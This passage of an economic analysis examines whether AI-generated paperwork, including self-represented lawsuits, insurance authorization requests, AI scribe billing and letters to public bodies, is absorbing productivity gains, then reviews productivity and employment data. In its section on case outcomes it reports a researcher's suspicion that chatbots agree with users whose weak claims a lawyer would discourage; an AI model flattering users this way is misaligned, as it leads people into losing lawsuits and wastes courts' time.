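Chatbots have been able to write a passable lawsuit, insurance appeal or planning objection for more than three years, so some of the extra paperwork that sceptics predict should be visible by now. The best evidence comes from the American federal courts, where people without lawyers now file far more cases than before, probably in large part because of AI. American health insurers and public bodies in several countries report similar pressure, but the evidence for it is weaker.

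### Lawsuits without lawyers

For nearly two decades, people representing themselves brought or defended about 11% of federal civil cases. That share rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The study used court records of about 4.5 million cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one faulty product. The number of cases with a self-represented party averaged about 23,200 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, an increase of 79%.

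Nearly all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who filed about 19,700 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. The number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. The rise was also concentrated in disputes that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases, while the self-represented share of patent and other complex cases barely moved. Both patterns make sense if the difficulty of writing a complaint used to keep people out, since only plaintiffs choose whether to go to court.

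To measure how much work these cases create, Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's running log of motions, responses, orders and hearings. They had good records for 54 of the 94 federal districts. By spring 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, because there were about 87% more cases per court and each had 38% more entries. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

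A docket entry can be a one-line scheduling notice or a hundred-page motion, so these counts measure activity rather than hours of work. Cases also took no longer to finish than before. Courts may have had some spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be giving each document less attention.

If AI caused the whole 79% rise by cutting the effort of filing to a tenth, the formula for the receiver's workload implies an elasticity of demand of only about 0.25. Filers would then be spending 82% less time on complaints in total, even though they filed more of them. But to keep their workload on these cases constant, the courts would have had to handle each docket entry in about 39% of the time it used to take.

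### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy argue that the surge is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare with.

They also ran a commercial AI detector called Pangram on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, and self-represented people are under-represented in it, so 18% is not an estimate of how many of them use AI.

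Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy ignored other reasons people end up in court without a lawyer. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't afford a lawyer. The federal government has also stopped bringing many cases on behalf of the public. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its lawyers.

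The debt explanation fits poorly with who is filing. People who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, and fewer self-represented defendants appeared in federal court in 2025 than before. Some people in financial trouble do sue, for example over a foreclosure, but the last severe recession had a much smaller effect on filings. Self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012 by Georgetown Law's count, and nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to court statistics cited in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

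The retreat of federal enforcement is a better explanation, at least for 2025, because civil rights cases grew especially fast. But it can't explain why the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the year to September 2024, before the change of president.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, the self-represented share of ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. All three authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

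This rules out explanations that would affect everyone at a courthouse, such as a new filing fee or a slow clerk's office. It does not rule out debt or weaker enforcement, which mostly affect people outside prison. Prisoners represent themselves in about 90% of their cases, so that share had little room to rise. But the gap remains when Zhang and colleagues measure it in odds instead of percentage points, which mostly removes that problem.

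Their most useful comparison may be with California's small-claims courts, where lawyers are not allowed to appear and a claim is a one-page form. Filings there have not risen. If hardship or anger at companies were sending more people to court, small-claims filings should have risen too. AI would have little effect on them, because it is not much help with a one-page form.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a similar difference within the federal courts. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers for three signs of AI writing: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse and an unusually varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written from scratch, but by only 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard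 forms. Some of this difference arises because the forms' printed wording hides the signs of AI.

These results also partly answer Georgetown Law's complaint that nobody had tested Pangram on legal documents. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, and Cohen-Sasson's method doesn't use Pangram. Detectors do miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, so the true share is more likely to be above these estimates than below them. The share may already be much higher in California's state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases.

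None of this shows whether people would have stayed out of court without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet answered that question. People who were going to sue anyway may have used a chatbot to write the complaint.

Vermont is the clearest case in which AI seems to have brought people to court. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024, almost all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide applications it had delayed. Applicants shared instructions online, and one wrote that they had drafted their lawsuit with Microsoft's Copilot and paid a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it.

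### What the new cases achieved

Those applicants had real grievances, and some had waited two years or more. The sceptics' argument is much weaker if most of the new plaintiffs are people whom difficult paperwork used to keep out of court. As with the tax appeals discussed earlier, outcomes can help show whether this is so. Shah and Levy counted how many self-represented cases ended within 180 days of filing, and recorded how they ended. The figures in the table are rounded totals for one quarter.

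| | Before AI | Spring 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that ended | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Settled | 390 (20%) | 900 (23%) | 510 (26%) |
| Dismissed by a judge | 1,200 (60%) | 2,500 (63%) | 1,300 (65%) |

The added cases settled slightly more often than the old ones, and judges also dismissed slightly more of them. Outright wins remained below 1%. If AI had mainly produced worthless lawsuits, the settlement rate should have fallen sharply. But a settlement doesn't show that a claim was good, because a company may pay a small sum to avoid answering more motions.

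Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Among finished cases that began with a free-form complaint, judges dismissed 61.1% of those whose complaints showed signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but citations don't help a plaintiff who has left out the facts needed to make the claim plausible. Cohen-Sasson also suspects that chatbots tend to agree with users whom a lawyer would have told to drop a weak case.

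The two studies are compatible. If AI wrote one complaint in seven, a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. Cohen-Sasson also had to leave out cases that were still pending, and recent cases that finish quickly are often the ones judges dismiss.

Individual cases have had mixed results. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to sue four universities that had rejected his son. When none would take the case, he and his son wrote the complaints with AI, and they have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. In another case, a plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, and the court eventually threw out her suit. The opposing lawyer thought AI had written them, and told Law360 Pulse that the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer.

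The new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Lawyers have not lost business overall. Zhang and colleagues report that household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend, though most of that gap had opened by 2021. So far AI has probably done more to add lawsuits than to replace lawyers.

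### Prior authorization

American health insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before certain scans, operations and drugs. The doctor's staff send a request with evidence that the patient meets the insurer's criteria. The insurer approves it, refuses it or asks for more information, and the doctor can appeal. The process may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. But insurers differ widely on which procedures need approval. Four large insurers between them require it for more than 5,000 procedures, and all four require it for only 3% of those.

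The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a workshop the institute held on this question in January 2026. Leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies attended on condition that they not be quoted by name. Their views are informed, but the institute did not run a trial, and most participants had a financial interest in the subject.

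Participants agreed that AI may make each request cheaper for the organisation handling it, but had seen no fall in costs for the system as a whole. Hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems send each other more and more messages about the same patient. One hospital participant said their queue of requests to review was growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions".

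A round of prior authorization costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, for a total of about $70. If AI halved that cost, the saving would disappear once the average request took two rounds instead of one. PHTI does not report how many rounds requests took before and after AI, so it is unknown whether this has happened.

Some of the extra paperwork would be worthwhile. In private Medicare plans, doctors and patients appeal only 12% of refusals, but they win 82% of those appeals. If AI led them to appeal the other 88% and they won half, insurers would have to reverse another 44% of all refusals. The cases people appeal now are probably the strongest, so half may be too high. Even so, many patients seem to go without care that their insurer would have paid for if someone had appealed.

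### AI scribes and coding intensity

Doctors in the United States bill each office visit at a level, up to 5, based on how complex it was, and higher levels pay more. Coding intensity is the complexity of visits as billed. An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the doctor's note, and it tends to record details that a hurried doctor would leave out. Those details can justify a higher level, much as the longer notes in electronic records did.

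After one hospital system that PHTI describes adopted an AI scribe, level 5 visits among established patients rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%. Monthly revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician. The figures come from a study that the scribe company Suki hosts on its website about its customers, so the hospital system is probably one of Suki's success stories.

DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) summarises a University of California, San Francisco, study of 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians. Physicians who used AI scribes billed about $3,044 more a year than colleagues who didn't, a quarter of the Suki figure. They also saw about 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase was for additional care.

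Insurers treat the rise in coding as a serious problem. In a survey of actuaries at 27 insurers, nearly 70% put AI documentation and coding among the three main reasons medical costs are rising faster. Labour, supplies and the amount of care people use still account for more of the increase. In October 2025 Cigna began paying many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the higher one. Other insurers compare a doctor's billing levels with those of other doctors with similar patients.

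The American Hospital Association calls the accusation unsubstantiated. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that hospitals treat older and sicker patients than they used to, that the rules for coding visits have changed, and that AI makes codes more accurate. The paper also accuses insurers of cutting payments automatically without reading the records, and often reversing the cuts on appeal. It says the same insurers describe their members as sicker when that raises their own payments from the government. A federal advisory commission put the resulting overpayment at $40 billion.

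The hospitals' point about insurers is fair, but ageing explains little of the change in coding when a doctor starts using a scribe. Insurers at PHTI's workshop reported an immediate jump in coding, and patients don't become sicker that month. The association's main evidence is a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in an index of how sick hospital patients are. That index is calculated from the codes that hospitals assign, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

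A higher code may still be the correct one. If doctors used to underbill complex visits because they had no time to write everything down, the scribe lets them collect what the rules already entitled them to. The San Francisco researchers could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more services, more accurate coding or exaggeration. Finding out would require comparing recordings of visits with the bills, but some tools don't keep the recordings, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO considers the overall effect on health spending uncertain.

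Even accurate coding can leave clinics worse off if insurers respond by cutting rates. Suppose half of all clinics adopt AI scribes and their bills rise by $8 a visit. Insurers' costs rise by $4 a visit on average, so they cut every clinic's rate by $4. Clinics with scribes are now $4 ahead and the others $4 behind, although care hasn't changed. Once the rest adopt scribes, insurers cut rates by another $4, and every clinic receives the same amount per visit as it did at the start but now has to pay for a scribe. Small and rural hospitals adopt such tools later, so they are behind for the longest.

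### How much time scribes save

Published figures for the time that AI scribes save seem to contradict each other. GAO cites a study in which clinicians saved two minutes per appointment, or 20% of their documentation time. PHTI gives about two hours per physician per year. Saving two minutes per appointment would add up to about 147 hours a year, at 20 appointments a day and 220 working days.

The figures differ partly because one is per appointment and the other is per year. A saving of two minutes per appointment adds up to two hours after 60 appointments, about three days' work. The yearly figure comes from a health system's first year with a scribe, so it probably averages in many doctors who rarely used it, whereas the two minutes is what the tool can save when a doctor does use it.

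The San Francisco study can be used as a rough check. If a visit takes 24 minutes, as in the clinics for American veterans, its 0.8 extra patients a week come to about 16 hours a year, well above two hours and far below 147. Doctors who chose to use scribes may have been busier to begin with, so even 16 hours could be too high.

Doctors therefore save some time. Coding a visit at a higher level uses little of that time, because it only moves money from insurers, and ultimately from employers and patients, to hospitals and clinics. The dispute that follows does create work, as insurers review notes and clinics appeal payment cuts.

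### Letters to public bodies

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for the same thing in government. They define flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They searched 12 countries and found 84 possible cases in 11 of them. In some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, new cases rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blame AI. Some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with fake medical certificates made by AI.

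Requests were longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, people had used a chatbot to write text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see AI agents using government websites on their own.

The 84 cases do not show how common flooding is. A language model did the search under human review, starting from 2,288 services, and fewer than one in twenty met the criteria. Each case needed an official or another reputable source to blame AI, and an overstretched office may find it easier to blame AI than its budget. Only 25 cases included figures on volume, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or quantitative claims and describe the strain so far as moderate.

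Britain shows how small the measured changes can be. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, has told public bodies that AI "may explain the increase in requests" that many of them received in 2025. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that requests rose by 6% in a year at Telford and Wrekin council, to 1,338, and by 7% in the London borough of Merton. In Telford that is about 76 extra requests, or one or two a week. The council's response rate still fell, but requests could easily have risen that much without AI.

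AI can greatly increase the number of planning objections. An AI-driven campaign in Manchester produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need about 53 hours to read them all. Planners weigh the arguments rather than the number of letters, so software that groups similar comments, like the tool in Greater Cambridge, could save most of that time unless every letter made a different argument.

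The local government ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils, told Peters that AI can help people who struggle to put their concerns into words. But in a growing number of cases AI makes complaints more complicated than they need to be, which slows responses to everyone. Shorter chatbot-written letters would serve both complainants and councils better.

### Whether the receivers are catching up

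The courts have the least help. Shah and Levy note that current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, and that only Congress can create more judgeships. They suggest relaxing the guidance, or sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main judges.

Governments introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Nearly all of these tools handle a single step, such as sorting public comments or spotting fake medical certificates. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of British council lawyers, said that using AI to reply "doesn't necessarily work". But Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology and Innovation doesn't expect higher costs, as long as councils also use AI to reduce their own administrative work.

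Insurers have gone furthest in speeding up their replies, but speed is not enough, because software that can answer a request in seconds can also send back another question in seconds. The most promising results come from software that prevents the back-and-forth. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a tool from the pharmacy company Optum Rx checked the insurer's requirements before the doctor sent a request. Optum Rx says appeals fell by 88% and refusals for missing information by 68%. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy and learns during the visit that the insurer will approve 12 immediately.

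From January 2027, a federal rule will require many insurers to make their requirements available to doctors' software. Insurers can still set different criteria for the same operation, so the software will find the requirements faster but won't simplify them.

### Fees, forms and redesign

In 14 of their 84 cases, Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had made it harder to apply. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. Dutch lawmakers stopped companies from collecting fees on certain requests about property valuations, which removed the companies' reason to send them in bulk. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests. The researchers expect such measures to work because they worked in earlier surges, but the study did not measure the results. They also warn that fees and compulsory appointments mostly deter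 people who are poor or less comfortable with computers.

A fee may have to be high to deter people from suing. Filing a federal lawsuit in the United States costs $405, yet the number of self-represented plaintiffs without a fee waiver rose by roughly 70% after ChatGPT's release. The rise might have been larger without the fee, but for someone who hopes to win thousands of dollars, $405 is less of a deterrent than weeks of drafting used to be.

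British public bodies already have some defences. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists a limit on the cost of answering an information request, a power to charge fees and a power to refuse vexatious requests. Parliament did not write these rules with AI in mind. Under the regulator's guidance on vexatious requests, public bodies consider how burdensome a request is and whether it has a serious purpose, whoever or whatever wrote it. This seems sensible, since people can also write nuisance letters without AI.

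Standard forms have the best record of limiting extra paperwork, although the evidence is indirect. California's one-page small-claims form leaves little for AI to add, and filings there have stayed flat. This is partly because the form had already made claiming easy, so few people were being put off. An agency that replaced a long free-text application with a short form might therefore get a rush of new applicants at first, but it could process them quickly, and no applicant could submit 4,000 pages. Evans says many British councils are considering a milder measure, a word limit on submissions.

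Larger redesigns are rare. Schmitz and colleagues recorded 13 redesigns, all small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Participants in PHTI's workshop proposed a bolder one, letting doctors skip prior authorization in return for a lower rate of pay. If prior authorization saves insurers 5% on treatment, a 5% discount would leave their treatment costs about the same, and both sides would save $70 a round. But doctors who order the most unnecessary tests would gain the most from accepting.

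## What productivity and employment figures show so far

Crowded courts and rising medical bills are evidence about particular institutions. If regulation and bureaucracy are absorbing enough of AI's gains to matter for the whole economy, this should also appear in national figures on productivity, jobs and AI use. Each of the four positions implies a different pattern in these figures.

| Position | Pattern it implies |
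|---|---|
| Slow sectors set the pace | Jobs and spending move to health care, schooling and similar work, and overall productivity grows slowly |
| Law and liability keep AI out | Regulated industries use AI less and gain less from it |
| Institutions use up the saved time | AI use is high, but administrative payrolls grow and output does not |
| AI makes red tape cheap | AI use is high, and administrative payrolls shrink with no loss of output |

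In the United States, jobs are moving to health care, white-collar employment is falling, and output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. All three trends have plausible explanations other than AI.

### Labour productivity

American output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the faster growth began at the end of 2022, an hour of work now produces about 4% more than it would have if the earlier rate had continued.

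The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the same rate, 2.4%, for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau had announced a lower figure a few weeks earlier, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth of 2.4% is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%, though growth was unusually slow in the 2010s.

These figures cover only businesses, so they exclude government and nonprofit institutions, including public schools and most American hospitals. Many of the places where cost disease should be strongest are therefore missing. Official productivity growth could speed up while sectors where productivity grows slowly took on more and more workers.

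Productivity growth has also slowed in manufacturing, which Baumol treated as a fast sector. Output per hour has grown by 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.0%. The slump began well before AI, as growth was even lower between 2007 and 2019.

### Total factor productivity

Part of the growth in labour productivity comes from extra equipment, which total factor productivity leaves out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits recent growth in private business as follows. The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.

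| Contribution, in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth in labour productivity | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Total factor productivity can still rise for reasons that have little to do with technology. A warehouse that runs its conveyor belts for an extra shift gets more out of the same equipment without improving it. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, total factor productivity rose by 1.1% before this adjustment and fell by 0.42% after it. But the adjusted series is erratic, and its quarterly growth within that year ranged from 2.4% to −2.2% at annual rates.

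Figures over a longer period are more reliable. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares 2005 to 2022 with early 2023 to mid-2026. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, but total factor productivity growth rose only from 0.5% to 0.7%, which accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Between 1996 and 2004, when firms were learning to use computers and the internet, total factor productivity grew by about 2% a year.

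AI may still have contributed to productivity growth through investment, some of which went into data centres and software. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* attributes the gains so far to better tools, which firms have to pay for.

### Doubts that AI is the cause

CSIS thinks most of the pickup in labour productivity comes from firms correcting their staffing. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did. From 2022 they hired less and let the surplus shrink, which raised output per hour without any new technology. Growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year, while output growth hardly changed. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

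CSIS also compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus staff through 2021 slowed their growth in hours worked the most afterwards. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries slowed hours growth the most or which raised productivity faster. One of the six used data on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the pickup. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed industry figures end in 2024, before AI agents became common at work. Firms can shed surplus staff only once, so that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the faster growth lasts. A shortage of workers could also explain the pickup. Li notes that unemployment has stayed near 4% while hiring has slowed, which suggests that growth in the supply of workers has slowed too. Firms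 that can't find staff have reason to economise on labour with or without AI.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began to assume that AI would raise output per worker. CSIS estimates that if the labour-driven part of the recent pickup reversed completely, the federal government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over a decade.

Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a language model to classify executives' remarks about productivity in about 490,000 earnings call transcripts from 2000 to 2025. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these remarks mentioned AI, but around 95% of the AI remarks were about future gains. Few executives reported gains already made, although they have good reason to tell shareholders about them. Fortune (2026) reports that the gains executives perceived were larger than those researchers could measure from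 company revenue.

Ozkan, interviewed in Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026), offers two explanations. One is bottlenecks, such as two people still having to find a time to meet however quickly AI drafts their documents. The other is that AI lowers the value of whatever it makes abundant, so the extra output adds little to measured GDP. Coey makes a similar argument about nearly free code. Kalyani adds that new technologies have typically taken 20 to 30 years to spread.

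Alberto Musalem, president of the same bank, gives cost disease as one possible reason for the missing gains and reorganisation as another. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), he explains that firms must first retrain staff and redesign their work, and much of this effort does not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. In the early years this dip is hard to distinguish from absorption, because in both cases people save time with AI but the firm produces no more. Musalem's staff estimated a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026.

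### Whether industries that use AI are pulling ahead

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found a link between AI use and productivity growth that CSIS did not. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. But AI use accounted for only 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries, and for under 3% of the differences in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s.

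CSIS looked for industries whose growth had sped up, while Çakır Melek and Miller first compared how fast industries were growing. Some of the heaviest users of AI were growing quickly long before ChatGPT. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecoms and data centres, has risen by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010.

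The same post reports a 13.7% rise in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy. This may be the clearest early sign of an AI effect. The sector produces about 5% of American GDP, so six extra points of growth there would add about 0.3 points nationally. Data centres also use a lot of equipment and few workers, so building more of them raises output per worker even if nobody works more efficiently.

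### Forecasts of the gain

Some forecasts imply that AI's effect would be hard to see even if institutions absorbed none of it. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, according to Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from a research group that favours light regulation. Acemoglu uses a rule called Hulten's theorem, which in this case amounts to

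gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP that the affected tasks produce × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect tasks accounting for about 4.6% of GDP and cut their costs by about 14.4%. Together these imply a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau's revision of a single year's labour productivity growth, from 2.1% to 2.4%, was more than four times as large as that annual gain.

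The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a larger effect. It estimates that AI could affect about 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% within two decades, and that savings on labour costs will rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. If labour makes up about 60% of the cost of the affected work, the same rule gives a gain of 1.5% at first and 3.6% later. Even the larger gain is less than 0.2 percentage points a year when spread over twenty years.

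Both forecasts rely largely on evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. AI can now do much longer and harder tasks, so it probably affects a larger share of GDP. Earlier research at the St. Louis Fed, which Lichtenberg cites, estimated that AI had raised productivity 1.1% by late 2024. That estimate converts the hours workers say they save into output, so it assumes that institutions absorb none of the gains.

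### Software as a comparison

Software developers use AI heavily and need no licence, so their industry shows how much of a gain can disappear without regulation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article about the study.

Bottlenecks alone could explain the gap. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. If designing, reviewing and testing take as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use, or may have improved each release without increasing the number of releases.

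Some of those remaining steps resemble bureaucracy. Companies review each other's code, run security checks and wait for app stores to approve new versions. But most of these steps follow private rules, which the companies could change without a new law. If only about a sixth of the extra activity reaches customers in software, a similar loss in a hospital or bank is not good evidence that regulation caused the loss.

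### Jobs in slow sectors

Employment is shifting as cost disease predicts. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, jobs in health and social care had grown three to four times as fast as total payrolls in the United States, Britain and Japan. The sector's share of all jobs was approaching 14 to 15%.

This shift can have had only a small effect on productivity growth so far. Suppose output per worker rises by 2.5% a year everywhere except in health and social care, where it stays the same. National growth would be about 2.13% with 15% of workers in that sector and about 2.08% with 17%. The share would take about five years to rise that much if total employment grew by 1% a year and jobs in the sector by 3.5%. In this example, the sector's existing size lowers growth far more than its recent expansion does.

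Ageing explains health care hiring at least as well as AI does. Haver Analytics emphasises that older people need more care and that hospitals are still working through backlogs from the pandemic. Health care would probably have added jobs at much the same rate without AI.

Wages fit Baumol's model less well. In the model, pay in sectors with slow productivity growth rises because workers elsewhere share fully in productivity gains. But in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay across American businesses rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers received 52.7% of business output in pay and benefits, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Employers in care and teaching therefore had to match much smaller raises than if pay had kept up with productivity.

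American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and hiring was flat in every major industry, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). A single month's figure is not very reliable, since PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions lowered the job figures for the previous two months by 78,000.

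### AI use in regulated industries

According to the Census Bureau surveys that Li cites, AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, and education is a classic slow sector. If the law were keeping AI out of large parts of the economy, we would expect heavily regulated industries to use it less.

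These surveys measure whether a firm uses AI at all. A bank that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that lets AI approve loans, so finance can have a high adoption figure despite strict limits on AI in its most important decisions. Results also depend on which firms are surveyed. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* reports AI use at about 30% among American businesses with more than 250 employees in the Census survey, but 88% in a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms.

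The gains are not clearly larger in less regulated industries either. Li compared how much each industry added to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution before the pandemic. Finance and education added no more than before, which fits the view that regulation or bureaucracy absorbs the gains. The information sector, which has far fewer rules, also added no more than before. The contribution from professional services rose most, although the sector includes licensed lawyers and accountants.

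The professional services category is too broad to settle much, because it also includes consultants and software contractors. Çakır Melek and Miller found that its gains came mainly from computer systems design and various smaller services, not from legal services. This fits the argument that licensing slows the use of AI, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that AI got good at programming first.

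### Administrative and white-collar work

The OECD estimates that compliance work made up 4.2% of American wages in 2024, barely more than in 2012. If new paperwork were using up the time AI saves, as sceptics expect, the number of people paid to do paperwork should be growing. To cancel a 1% productivity gain in all other work, the compliance share would have to reach about 5.2%, which would take nearly sixty years at the pace since 2012.

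A sudden increase in compliance officers in 2026 would not show up yet, and would appear only gradually, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates their number once a year from employer surveys that it pools over three years. Government payrolls are also a poor test of AI's effect, because the president's cuts to federal staff would have shrunk them whether or not AI had reduced the work.

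Fruits and Stout describe a study by Choi and Xie (2025) in which accountants who used AI served 18% more clients a week, closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. The extra detail could help a client spot a problem, or it could be paperwork that nobody reads. It did not absorb all the time saved, since the accountants also served more clients. However, accountants who chose to use AI may have been more productive already.

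White-collar employment as a whole is shrinking, whereas Parkinson's law predicts that it would grow. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios. They attribute the gap to a lack of hiring and consider AI a possible cause. The number of compliance staff could still be growing.

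The decline in employment among young workers bears most directly on whether regulation and bureaucracy absorb the gains from AI. When a firm stops hiring juniors because AI does their work, it turns the time saved into a smaller payroll. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to estimate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16% relative to trend. An August 2026 update put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed stable.

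Interest rates could explain some of this. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, as chatbots were spreading. Technology and finance firms that had hired many graduates when borrowing was cheap cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which removes much of this effect. But a firm short of money may stop hiring juniors before it dismisses experienced staff.

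Other studies found less of an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, using Danish administrative records, found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab saw no clear relationship between AI exposure and American unemployment up to August 2025. Unemployment figures would not capture much of the effect if graduates took jobs outside their field or stayed at university. The Danish records end before most firms had AI that could complete a whole task alone.
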